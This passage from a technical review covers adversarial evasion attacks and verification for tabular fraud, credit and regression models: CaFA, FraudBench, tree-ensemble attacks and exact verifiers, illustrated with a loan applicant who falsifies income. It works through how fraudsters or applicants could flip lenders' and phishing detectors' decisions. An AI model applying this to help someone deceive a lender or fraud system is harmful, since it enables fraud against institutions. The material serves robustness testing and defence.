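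Running MOEVA for more generations can also make it less effective. Against TabTransformer on Lending Club, its success rate peaked at about 100 generations and then fell. The selection step has to balance three objectives, and it probably discarded successful rows in favour of others that were closer to the original. Using a population ten times as large fixed this but took 3.4 times as long.

### Mined rules and the attacker's effort

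These attacks require someone to write down the rules. *CaFA* (Cost-aware Feasible Attacks; Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead extracts them from the training data, using a method from database research. The rules are denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of rows. For loans, one might be that if two rows have the same rate and term, the one with the larger amount cannot have the smaller instalment. CaFA tolerates violations of up to 1%, so a few mistyped records do not prevent it from finding a real rule.

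CaFA checks a new row by comparing it with reference rows from the training data. Suppose the reference is the $10,000 loan at $332.14 a month. An altered row with an amount of $11,000 and an instalment of $320 would break the constraint, but an instalment of $340 would pass, although the formula requires $365.36. Mined constraints like this one catch gross errors but can miss smaller departures from an exact formula.

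Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the mined constraints' completeness, the share of genuine test rows that pass, and their soundness, the share of deliberately broken rows that they catch. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the chosen set of 5,000 constraints had a completeness of 88.3% and a soundness of 75.1%. A set of 3.5 million constraints caught every broken row but passed only 14% of the genuine ones.

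CaFA has three stages. First, a variant of PGD called TabPGD changes numerical columns in proportion to their ranges, rounds values in integer columns, and switches categorical values only from one full category to another. CaFA then repeats TabPGD, each time freezing the column that contributes least, to find a row with fewer changes. Finally, a logic solver adjusts as few columns as possible, and at most half of them, until the row satisfies the mined constraints.

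CaFA thus measures effort by the largest change to any numerical column, as a share of that column's range, and by the number of columns changed. The experiments limited the largest change to 1/30 of the range, which is two years if ages run from 20 to 80. In successful feasible rows, the attack changed 15% to 30% of the columns on average.

On the bank data, the choice of constraints had a large effect on CaFA's feasible success rate, which was about 78% with a poor set and about 30% with a good one. But weak attacks can make constraints look more protective than they are. Sheatsley and colleagues reported success rates of at most 60% on phishing data under constraints from a different mining method, and concluded that such constraints make models considerably more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues reached 87.6% with constraints from that same mining method.

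They also tried the attack on 11 real phishing websites, editing each page and its address by hand to match the altered row. This worked for up to about 55% of the sites. One of them needed only an address one character longer with one fewer digit, and an email function that never runs. The mined constraints gave no advantage over limiting the number of columns changed, because they missed subtle relations between the shares of different kinds of link on a page, and a row can satisfy every rule in the test and still be impossible to build.

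### When the tester enforces the rules

In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) kept the data, model and budget fixed and varied only how the test handled rules and masks. In their unconstrained protocol, the attack ignores the rules and every altered row counts. The filtered protocol uses the same altered rows but discards any that break a rule. The constrained protocol repairs the row after each step of the attack. The masked protocol repairs the row in the same way and applies a mutability mask.

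The benchmark covers four datasets: real card payments (CCFD), online payments (IEEE-CIS), simulated card payments (Sparkov) and Lending Club loans. The three model families are a small neural network, the tree ensemble XGBoost, and an average of those two with logistic regression. All main results use an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and three random seeds. The benchmark measures PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks the rare frauds or defaults above everything else. It also counts feasible flips, which are feasible rows that change the model's prediction.

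The next table shows the neural network's PR-AUC under CAPGD, with the average number of feasible flips in brackets. CAPGD ran without any rules in the first two protocols.

| Data | Before attack | Unconstrained | Filtered | Constrained | Masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 (3.7) | 0.306 (3.7) | 0.105 (2,071.0) | 0.105 (2,832.3) |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (93.7) | 0.412 (4.3) |
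| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17.0) | 0.501 (13.0) |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | 0.598 (0) | – | – |

On Lending Club, filtering out infeasible rows makes a vulnerable model look almost perfectly safe. The unconstrained attack flipped thousands of predictions, but it changed the loan amount and the instalment separately, so only 3.7 flips, about one in a thousand, satisfied the formula linking them. When the attack recalculated the instalment after each step, feasible flips rose to 2,071.0 with the same model and budget. The low first count therefore reflects how rarely the first attack produced valid rows.

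The mask raised the count of feasible flips further, to 2,832.3, even though it takes options away from the attacker. The total number of flips hardly changed. Under the constrained protocol, 73.2% of flips were feasible, which implies about 2,829 in all. With the mask, every flip was feasible, probably because the repair covers the instalment formula but not rules such as "open accounts do not exceed total accounts", and the mask freezes the credit-bureau columns in which the attack would break those rules. The columns that borrowers control were enough on their own to flip about as many predictions.

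PR-AUC shows none of this, as it is 0.105 under all three protocols that keep the altered rows. That is about as low as it can go, because with 20% defaults, a ranking that places every default below every repaid loan scores about 0.11. The count of feasible flips also has a weakness. It includes changes in both directions, so some of the 2,832 may be sound borrowers whom the attack turned into predicted defaulters, which no applicant would want.

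On IEEE-CIS, the mask had the opposite effect. The unconstrained attack produced no feasible rows, largely because it left fractions in the one-hot columns. Restoring those columns after each step gave 93.7 feasible flips, and adding the mask cut that to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain that this model relies mostly on columns that the payment platform controls, so an attacker who cannot change them can do little. That is plausible, but the result depends on a deliberately cautious mask. If customers can influence some of the frozen columns indirectly, for example by how often they pay, 4.3 is too low.

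According to the published formulas, the constrained attacks also cannot switch a category. With a budget of 0.1, a one-hot group such as (1, 0, 0) can move no further than (0.9, 0.1, 0.1). The repair, like AURORA's, keeps only the largest value, so it always restores the original category. All feasible flips on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov must therefore come from numerical columns, even though a real fraudster can easily pick another product or merchant.

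The CCFD columns are anonymised, so there are no rules to enforce and filtering changes nothing. The dataset is therefore a useful control, but it provides little evidence about robustness. Zeng and colleagues used 10% of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, so the CCFD test set contains only about ten frauds. The standard deviation of the PR-AUC under attack was 0.262 across seeds.

### Why the model rankings reverse

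To compare the three model families, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's outputs. They ran it under the unconstrained and filtered protocols. The PR-AUC figures were:

| Data | Protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Average of models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtered | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
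| Lending Club | Unconstrained | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Lending Club | Filtered | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | Unconstrained | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| Sparkov | Filtered | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network goes from best to worst and XGBoost from worst to best. On Lending Club, the average overtakes XGBoost for first place, but by only 0.007. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first and the other two swap places.

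The filtered figures probably have little to do with robustness. For the neural network they are 0.432, 0.305 and 0.625, compared with 0.433, 0.308 and 0.626 before any attack. In the earlier CAPGD test on IEEE-CIS, the filter rejected every altered row. Dropping those rows would have left PR-AUC undefined, yet the filtered score was identical to the score before the attack. The filter apparently replaces each rejected row with the original. If so, the filtered figures mostly rank models by ordinary predictive performance, and a lender that chose XGBoost on this basis would be choosing the most accurate model.

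The filter's effect also depends on the attack. On Lending Club, 38.9% of the rows that Square Attack produced against the neural network passed the rules, compared with 0.1% for CAPGD. The researchers did not run Square Attack with the rules built in, so their ranking does not show which model family best withstands an attacker who submits only valid rows.

Under the masked protocol, adversarial training, which adds attacked rows to the training data, raised the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on Lending Club, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. Clipping values more than three standard deviations from the average did not help, presumably because an attack that moves each column by 0.1 rarely depends on such extreme values. However, adversarial training is not reliable for every network. In Simonetto and colleagues' experiments on Lending Club,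 it raised TabTransformer's accuracy under CAA from 7.9% to 70.3%, but TabNet classified none of the unpaid loans correctly even without an attack.

### Success and realism

A feasible row can still look suspicious to an analyst. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for five white-box attacks on 11 datasets and four models, without enforcing rules or a mask. For each altered row, it recorded the distance from the original, the share of columns changed and whether the row was a statistical outlier. The outlier test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how columns usually vary together. For instance, a large loan may be common with a high income but rare with a low one.

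Three of the attacks, including PGD, limit the largest change to any column. The other two, DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner, look for the shortest straight-line route to a different label. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, and COMPAS, which holds criminal-justice records, the first group fooled the models more often. But practically all of their altered rows were outliers:

| Data | Three attacks with a limit per column | DeepFool | Carlini & Wagner |
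| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | about 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 22–51% | 6–9% |
| Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

The ranges cover the four models. This trade-off comes partly from the settings. He and colleagues compared the attacks at the budget where success most often stopped rising, which was 0.3 of a column's range for the first group. If ages run from 20 to 80, that budget allows a change of 18 years, nine times what CaFA allows. The Carlini & Wagner attack looks inconspicuous in some tests because it changed almost nothing and often failed. But on the Electricity data it fooled three of the four models nearly every time with few outliers, so an attack can succeed without making rows conspicuous.

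Outlier rates also don't show whether a row is possible. The loan with an instalment $2.57 too low would pass a statistical outlier test, while a genuine applicant with a very unusual income might fail it. An attack can also produce impossible rows by changing too many one-hot columns. Adult has eight categorical features spread over 99 one-hot columns, and a valid row can differ from the original in at most two columns per feature, or 16 in total. He and colleagues found that PGD changed about half of all one-hot columns and suggest that it copes well with categories, but changing about 50 of Adult's columns produces impossible rows.

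None of the four studies tested a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, so the success rates above can't be applied to these models. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables, and it reads labelled example rows together with the row it has to classify. Because it is a neural network, gradient attacks on that row should be possible in principle. An attacker could also change the examples, which can alter the prediction without any change to the row itself.

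### Why a budget is not a cost

Zeng and colleagues describe their budget of 0.1 as a stress test and leave limits based on money or profit to future work. The loan applicant's case shows how much such limits can differ from a distance budget. Based on the slopes in her earlier example, she could get below the lender's cutoff by declaring about €3,400 more income, a scaled distance of 0.21, or by showing about €6,000 more in savings, a distance of 0.75. A test with a budget of 0.5 would find the income change but miss the savings change. Yet the savings change would be easier to make, because her brother could lend her the money for a week, while the extra income would require a forged payslip.

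In practice, an attacker's effort and expense also tend to rise in steps. Once she has decided to forge a payslip, adding €10,000 takes no more work than adding €3,400, although it may be easier to detect. In the phishing case study, adding a character to a web address was trivial, but a larger change could have meant buying a new domain. CaFA's count of changed columns reflects these steps better than distance does, but it treats all columns as equally difficult to change.

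Some changes follow automatically from another change but can still count towards the budget. A borrower who asks for $11,000 instead of $10,000 alters one number, which raises the instalment by about $33. The final check in CAA counts both changes towards the distance. FraudBench applies its budget before the repair that updates the instalment, so the instalment can move further than $\varepsilon$ allows. The two tests can therefore treat the same loan request differently even when their budgets are the same.

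Assigning a cost to each change would better reflect what an attacker faces. The tester would set a cost for changing each column, look for the cheapest feasible row that flips the decision, and compare its cost with what the attacker stands to gain. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, earlier work used costs that people assigned by hand, which ties the result to one domain. That might be acceptable for the lender, since its fraud investigators probably know roughly what a forged payslip costs.

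## Tree ensembles: why attacks fail and what can be proved

CAPGD and similar attacks follow the gradient, or slope, of the model's output, but a tree ensemble has no useful gradient. A decision tree compares one column at a time with a fixed value, the split point, and each chain of comparisons ends in a leaf that holds a number. A random forest averages the leaf values of its trees, while a boosted model such as XGBoost or CatBoost adds them up. The output is constant between split points, so the gradient there is zero. The output can jump at a split point, and where it does, the gradient is undefined.

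### A fall of €900

Suppose the lender's probability model is a tree ensemble with a single income split at €40,000. An applicant who earns €40,900 gets a predicted default probability of 0.22, above the cutoff of 0.20. If she earned €40,000 or less, the prediction would be 0.19. Ordinary training doesn't prevent a model from predicting higher risk at a higher income, and a few unusual training records can cause it to do so.

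To estimate the slope, an attacker queries incomes of €40,899 and €40,901 and gets 0.22 both times. Income therefore looks useless to the attack, yet declaring €900 less would get her approved.

Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates slopes in this way. For each column $j$ it computes

$$\hat g_j = \frac{\ell(x + h e_j) - \ell(x - h e_j)}{2h}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $e_j$ changes only column $j$, and $h$ is a small step, usually 0.0001. Each estimate costs two queries. On the lender's scaled income column, a step of 0.0001 is €1.60.

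ZOO failed on the CatBoost model that Silva and colleagues tested, with or without constraints and with or without a target class. They give no reason, but the likely one is that the model's output is flat between splits. Two of the model's four features are categorical, and a split on a one-hot column normally lies at 0.5, which a step of 0.0001 from 0 or 1 cannot reach. Another feature is a count of bytes. If that column was unscaled, a step of that size could not reach a split halfway between two whole numbers either.

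With a wider step of €1,600, the attacker would compare incomes of €39,300 and €42,500, get outputs of 0.19 and 0.22, and learn that a lower income helps. But the attacker has to choose the step without knowing where the splits are, and a wide step can skip a narrow interval in which the output is different.

CAPGD fails on trees for the same reason. Without a gradient, it has no direction to move the row in, so the model's score under attack equals its clean score. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat the CAPGD results for XGBoost in FraudBench as repeats of the clean result and advise readers to judge tree models by black-box attacks. A reader who misses that note could mistake XGBoost for a perfectly robust model.

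### Attacks that need no gradient

HopSkipJump needs only labels. It works as follows:

1. Find any row that gets a different label, however far away it is.
2. Search along the straight line between that row and the original, halving the interval each time, until the row sits just across the decision boundary.
3. Make many small random changes to this row and query the label of each result. Average the changes, counting those that return to the original label as negative. The average points away from the boundary, into the region with the new label.
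4. Jump in that direction, shortening the jump if the new label is lost, and go back to step 2.

This works on trees because the attack takes its measurements at the boundary, where the output jumps. For the applicant, the boundary is an income of €40,000. About half of the small random changes around it would produce an approval, and those changes all lower the income. Changes to the other columns roughly cancel out.

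The measurements in step 3 take many queries, usually 100 in the first round and growing with the square root of the round number. Ten rounds need about 2,250 queries and 50 rounds about 24,000, not counting the searches in step 2.

Square Attack needs the model's output probabilities. It moves every column at random to the upper or lower edge of the budget, then repeatedly picks a group of columns, draws new edges for them, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The groups get smaller as the attack proceeds. On images, the groups are square patches of pixels, but neighbouring columns in a table have no special relation, so a tabular version has to group columns in some other way. Each attempt uses one query, so the tester sets the total number of queries in advance.

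Square Attack can cross flat steps because it always moves a column by the full budget. With a budget of 0.1, the applicant's income moves by €1,600, which is enough to cross the split. However, the attack tests only the two ends of the allowed range. If the model returned 0.19 only for incomes between €39,500 and €40,000, Square Attack would test €39,300 and €42,500 and miss those incomes.

In the AURORA case study, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of 1,000 predictions without constraints and 42.9% after AURORA repaired the rows. Each run took a little over three minutes. For the Boundary Attack, the share of changed predictions fell from 68.8% to 9.4%. A2PM was much faster and changed 89.2%. Silva and colleagues had set it to switch categories with a probability of 0.8 and to move numerical columns by a ratio of up to 0.2. Such large moves cross many splits, so A2PM hardly needs to search.

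FraudBench's results on XGBoost are harder to interpret. On Lending Club, Square Attack flipped an average of 290 of XGBoost's predictions and 2,797 of the neural network's, although it ran for 540 seconds on XGBoost and 29 on the network. XGBoost may be more robust, or Square Attack's random search may miss more of the flips that exist for XGBoost.

The choice of attack can matter even more. On the anonymised card payments, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. But HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change that flips a prediction, without a fixed limit on its size. Unless Zeng and colleagues discarded rows that had moved by more than 0.1, the two attacks were not held to the same limit. They ran HopSkipJump on only some of the datasets and seeds because it takes a lot of computation, and left it out of their model rankings.

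### Searching every possible row

An exact verifier finds the smallest change that flips a row's prediction, or proves that no change within the budget does. This is possible because the ensemble's output is piecewise constant, which is also why gradient attacks fail. A column with $K$ split points has only $K+1$ intervals, and moving a value within its interval doesn't change the output. The infinitely many possible rows therefore reduce to a finite number of boxes, each combining one interval per column.

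The number of boxes is finite but can be enormous. Seven columns with 100 split points each give $101^7$ boxes, or about 107 trillion. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree ensemble can return a positive number at all. A fast method that works for every ensemble probably doesn't exist, because it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

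Their proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into trees. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Each clause becomes one tree, which returns 1 if the clause holds and minus the number of clauses if it doesn't. With 13 clauses, the trees sum to 13 if every clause holds and to 12 − 13 = −1 if one doesn't. The sum can therefore be positive only if the puzzle has a solution.

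This result concerns the worst case, and real ensembles are often easier. Kantchelian and colleagues express the search as a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. Each split gets a variable $p$, which is 1 if the column is below the split point and 0 otherwise. Each leaf gets a variable $l$, which is 1 if the row ends there. For a row with a negative score, the programme is

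$$\min \sum_i w_i p_i + C \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k v_k l_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k \in T} l_k = 1 \ \text{for every tree } T$$

where $v_k$ is the value in leaf $k$, and the weights $w_i$ and the constant $C$ turn the chosen intervals into a distance from the original row. Further constraints keep the variables consistent. An income below €40,000 is also below €45,000, for instance, and a leaf can be active only if the splits above it agree.

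The programme can also include rules that AURORA's attacks apply only afterwards. For a categorical feature with three one-hot columns, one extra equation requires exactly two of them to be below 0.5. The debt rule is linear, so it should also fit if the tester adds variables for the debts themselves. The instalment formula fits only if the rate and term stay fixed, because otherwise it isn't linear.

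Kantchelian and colleagues also allow a separate weight for changing each column, whatever the size of the change. Once the lender has set a weight for each kind of change, such as a forged payslip, the solver can find the changes that flip the prediction with the lowest total weight.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the programme on images of handwritten digits. It found the smallest changes for a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and for a random forest with 80 trees of depth up to 22. But for a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 6, hardened by training on attacked examples, the solver was still running after a day.

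### Bounding the trees separately and together

Calculating a range that must contain the output is faster than finding the exact answer. For example, a model might have two trees and one column, $A$. Tree 1 returns 2 if $A$ is at most 0.5, and 5 otherwise. Tree 2 returns 4 if $A$ is at most 0.6, and 1 otherwise. The original row has $A = 0.55$ and the budget is 0.1, so $A$ can lie anywhere between 0.45 and 0.65.

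Within that range, tree 1 can return 2 or 5 and tree 2 can return 1 or 4. Adding the two lowest and the two highest values puts the sum between 3 and 9. This takes almost no time, but a sum of 3 would require $A$ to be at most 0.5 and above 0.6 at once. Looking at the trees together removes that combination:

| Value of A | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 to 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
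| Above 0.5, up to 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.65 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The true range is 6 to 9. Suppose the classifier refuses applicants with a sum above 5. The separate bounds can't rule out an approval, because they allow a sum of 3. The joint bounds prove that no change within the budget can turn this refusal into an approval. With a cutoff of 7, the same table would show that the decision can flip, since moving $A$ to 0.5 lowers the sum to 6.

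Now suppose the model is a regression model that predicts losses in hundreds of euros. The calculation doesn't change, and the range itself is the result. An attacker can lower the prediction from €900 to €600 but no further, and can't raise it at all. The separate bounds would have allowed a fall to €300. Unlike an attack success rate for regression, this range doesn't depend on how large a change the tester counts as a success.

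### Faster bounds

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. For a single tree, the algorithm finds the exact smallest change by measuring the distance from the row to the box of every leaf with a different label. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree. For an ensemble, it merges trees in small groups, keeps only the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap, and adds up the best value from each group to get a bound. Merging more trees tightens the bound, and merging all of them gives the exact answer.

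They compared their bound with the exact programme and with a label-only attack on boosted models. The table shows the average smallest change, with all columns scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Data | Found by attack | Exact minimum | Guaranteed by bound | Time, exact | Time, bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
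| Web spam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| Forest cover | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.39 s |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |

The exact figures for forest cover and HIGGS are averages over 50 rows, and all others over 500. On web spam, the attack's average was about 35 times the true minimum, so a tester who relied on it would have thought the model far more robust than it was. On the breast cancer and diabetes data, the exact programme was also faster than the attack, which took about two seconds per row. For small tree models, a tester who has the model file has little reason to rely on an attack alone.

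*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced the Veritas algorithm, which picks one leaf per tree and always extends the most promising partial combination. It scores each partial combination by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. If time runs out, it still returns a range for the highest possible output, normally with a concrete row that reaches the lower end.

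Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on four datasets, two of them regression tasks (insurance losses and Californian housing data). They set 2,160 random problems for each dataset. Each problem was to find the highest output of an ensemble under limits on the columns, within 30 seconds, and the ensembles had 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8. Veritas solved three to five times as many problems exactly as Chen and colleagues' method. On three of the datasets, including both regression tasks, the gap between its upper and lower bounds on the highest output was at most half the upper bound in over 95% of cases. This is good progress, but it may not be precise enough for a lender. If the upper bound were €2,000, for example, a gap of half would put the highest possible loss between €1,000 and €2,000.

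### Model size and running time

In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) ran the exact programme on models for six datasets, which took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds on the test sets. In separate tests on random forests with 5 to 125 trees of depth 3 to 9, the time grew roughly exponentially with both depth and the number of trees. Boosted models took about a tenth as long as random forests, though the models also differed in size.

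Random forests can instead be easier to verify than boosted models when the bounds are simple. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes a check that predicted probabilities always stay between 0 and 1. Simple bounds confirmed this for every random forest within a fraction of a second but were too loose for boosted models. The likely reason is that a random forest averages numbers that are already between 0 and 1, whereas boosted trees correct each other with positive and negative values. Adding up the worst case for each tree ignores those corrections.

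Gerlach and colleagues' most striking result is on the IEEE-CIS online payments data, where an attack budget of only 0.000152 reduced a random forest's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.10 and a boosted model's from 0.76 to 0.03. Forests trained with the Groot method, which accounts for possible attacks when choosing each split, kept an accuracy of 0.76 and took 2.5 seconds to train.

There are two reasons for caution about the size of that fall. The simulated attacker could change every column, including those the payment platform controls, without having to follow any rules. The result also evidently depends heavily on the individual model's settings. The researchers had chosen the budget to make a random forest lose about a tenth of its accuracy, but the forest they then trained lost 87%.

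Recent methods handle larger models. *CERBO* (2026) certifies XGBoost and LightGBM models of up to 1,000 trees in a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person. On the paper's own models, the exact programme took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds. CERBO deals with recourse, meaning changes that would get a refused applicant approved, so its speeds don't carry over directly to a security test. But both problems require calculating which outputs a person can reach with permitted changes.

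### From proofs to a rate

Verification needs every split point and leaf value, so the lender's own testers can run it, but a tool that reaches the model only through a web address cannot. Chen and colleagues' method accepts any range for each column, so the testers can apply a mutability mask by allowing no change in the fixed columns.

Leaving out a rule such as the debt rule doesn't invalidate a proof of safety, because if no row in the permitted range flips the decision, no feasible row in that range does either. But the omission can make the model look worse than it is, because the verifier may find an impossible row that flips the decision.

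A verifier can therefore add an upper limit to the lower limit that an attack provides. In the earlier example, an attack got 60 of 400 refused applicants approved, or 15%. Suppose those 60 altered rows are feasible, and a verifier proves that 310 of the other 340 applicants can't get approved within the same budget but runs out of time on the remaining 30. Then the share of these 400 applicants who could get approved within that budget, using any attack, is between 15% and 22.5%.

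*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) uses counting to measure how much of the input space is sensitive to a change, not just whether any of it is. Its approximate counter, XCount, had negligible error on most of the problems that an exact counter could solve within 30 minutes. Its accuracy on harder problems is less certain because there is no exact count to compare it with.

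## Evasion tests on regression and forecasting models

A small change to an application usually leaves a classifier's label unchanged, but if the lender's loss model is a linear model or a neural network, almost any change alters its prediction, even if only from €1,650 to €1,648. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, point out that this rules out the usual goal for classifiers, which is that a small change to the input should have no effect. A neural network that met this goal everywhere would predict the same loss for every applicant. Before running an evasion test on the loss model, the tester therefore has to decide which changes in the predicted loss count as harm.

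### Four definitions of success

Suppose that feasible changes within the budget can move the applicant's predicted loss anywhere between €1,590 and €1,730. Whether the attack has succeeded depends on the goal:

| Goal | Condition | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest deviation | Maximise $\lvert f(x')-f(x)\rvert$ | – | €80, upwards |
| Deviation beyond a tolerance $\theta$ | $\lvert f(x')-f(x)\rvert \ge \theta$ | $\theta$ = €100 | Fails |
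| Chosen target value $t$ | Minimise $\lvert f(x')-t\rvert$ | $t$ = €1,500 | Misses by €90 |
| Value below a chosen bound $b$ | $f(x') \le b$ | $b$ = €1,600 | Succeeds |

The largest deviation is a sensible stress test, but here it is an increase in predicted loss, which no applicant wants. The bound is closest to what she wants, provided the lender treats applicants with a predicted loss below €1,600 differently. A target value suits an attacker who profits from one particular number, such as a trader who knows which power forecast would move the electricity price.

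An evasion test on a regression model can use a tolerance to decide whether a change in the prediction counts as a successful attack. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, used one in an early test of models that predict a car's steering angle from camera images. They defined an altered image as adversarial if it moved the predicted angle by at least $\theta$, and they trained a network to add fog that minimised $\theta$ minus the deviation. Because $\theta$ is a constant in that expression, training tries to maximise the deviation whatever value $\theta$ has, and $\theta$ only determines which images count as adversarial afterwards. A tester can therefore run one attack for the largest deviation, store the result for each row, and calculate the success rate for any tolerance later.

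Choosing the tolerance is harder. A relative tolerance of 10% means €165 for this applicant and €2 for someone with a predicted loss of €20. One option comes from Nguyen and Raff's defence, which penalises a network during training when its predictions move too much. It allows a prediction to move by as much as the outcomes of a row and its nearest neighbour in the training data differ. That would work for house prices but badly for individual loans, where one borrower can repay everything and a nearly identical one can cost the lender thousands.

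### A changed prediction and a larger error

Suppose the applicant's true expected loss is €1,550, so the model's prediction of €1,650 is €100 too high. An attack that lowers the prediction to €1,590 changes it by €60 and reduces the error to €40. Raising it to €1,730 instead changes it by €80 and increases the error to €180. The rise in error can't exceed the change in the prediction, but it can be much smaller or even negative. If a test reports only error, the applicant's success in lowering the prediction would therefore appear as an improvement.

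The true expected loss is unknown, and the lender can observe only what happened to past loans. If a borrower repaid in full, the loss was zero, and any attack that lowers her prediction makes it more accurate. An attack that maximises error against outcomes will push predictions up for people who repaid and down for people who defaulted, so the attacker must know which borrowers defaulted. In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang (2025) define worst-case error against the true relation between inputs and average outcome, partly because the attacker then doesn't need to know the outcome in advance. They contrast this with error against the observed outcome, and with a training objective that adds the change from the model's own clean prediction to the ordinary error.

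All of this assumes that the true value does not change. Nguyen and Raff state this assumption and acknowledge that it isn't strictly true. A real raise, like a smaller loan, would lower the applicant's true expected loss. If she only claims the raise, the model responds correctly to a false input.

Even a perfect model would fail some evasion tests. If a loss model matched the true relation exactly, a false income would still lower its output. Peng and Yang prove that, for smooth relations, the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve has two parts. One is the ordinary estimation error, which shrinks with more data. The other depends on the size of the attack and the smoothness of the true relation, and more data does not remove it. This second part dominates once the attack exceeds a critical size.

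### The worst case for a linear model

For a linear model, the tester can work out the largest deviation without running an attack. Take a model with three scaled inputs and weights of 3, −2 and 0.5. A change $\delta$ to the inputs moves the output by

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x) = 3\delta_1 - 2\delta_2 + 0.5\delta_3$$

Under an L-infinity budget of 0.1, each input can move by 0.1 independently. The worst change moves each one in the direction of its weight's sign, which gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and a shift of

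$$\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j| = 0.1 \times (3 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.55$$

Under an L2 budget the inputs share the allowance, so it pays to spend most of it on the largest weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best change is proportional to the weights themselves, about (0.082, −0.055, 0.014), and the shift is

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{13.25} \approx 0.364$$

Reversing every sign lowers the output by the same amount. This amount doesn't depend on the row, as long as the altered row is feasible, so every applicant is equally exposed in this model.

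The significance of a 0.55 shift depends on the spread of the model's predictions. If their standard deviation is 1, the shift is 55% of it, enough to move an average case to about the 71st percentile of a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 10, the shift is only 5.5% of it and would probably be hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary error. The corresponding L2 figures are 36% and 3.6%. The budget applies to scaled inputs and doesn't account for the output's scale, so a lender that switched its output from euros to cents would make the shift 100 times as large under the same budget.

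Random changes do much less damage than chosen ones. If each input moves by 0.1 up or down at random, the output of this model moves by 0.30 on average. The gap widens with the number of inputs because random changes tend to cancel each other out. With 100 equal weights, the worst-case change in output is about 12.5 times the average change for random signs.

### Neural networks and the Jacobian

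A neural network isn't linear, but over a small enough range it nearly is:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with a row for each output and a column for each input. With one output, it is a single row, and the formulas above still apply with that row in place of the weights, but the slopes now differ from applicant to applicant. Nguyen and Raff describe the corresponding upper limit. If the output never changes by more than $K$ times the size of the input change, no attack can move it by more than $K\varepsilon$. In the linear example, $K$ is 5.5 for L-infinity and 3.64 for L2. For a network, a single $K$ has to cover the steepest region, so it gives a loose bound in flatter ones.

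One evasion test covered small networks with one hidden layer on six regression tasks, using an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Ten gradient steps raised the mean squared error from 14.7 to 48.9 for Boston house prices (in thousands of dollars) and from 94 to 522 for the position of CT scan slices. A single step raised the errors to 48.3 and 516, which suggests that these networks were close to linear within the budget.

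Their results also show that a relative rise in error can be misleading. On a dataset of murders per community, the attack raised an undefended network's mean squared error by 9%, from 1,840 to 2,010. It raised the error of the network trained with their defence by 14%, from 252 to 287. The defended network is weaker when judged by relative rise, although its error under attack is a seventh of the undefended network's.

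Nguyen and Raff didn't compare their attacks with random noise. Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems*, did, on tabular data that included flight records from industry. Their attack belongs to a family for which Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, had already derived closed-form solutions, covering both classification and regression. It works as follows:

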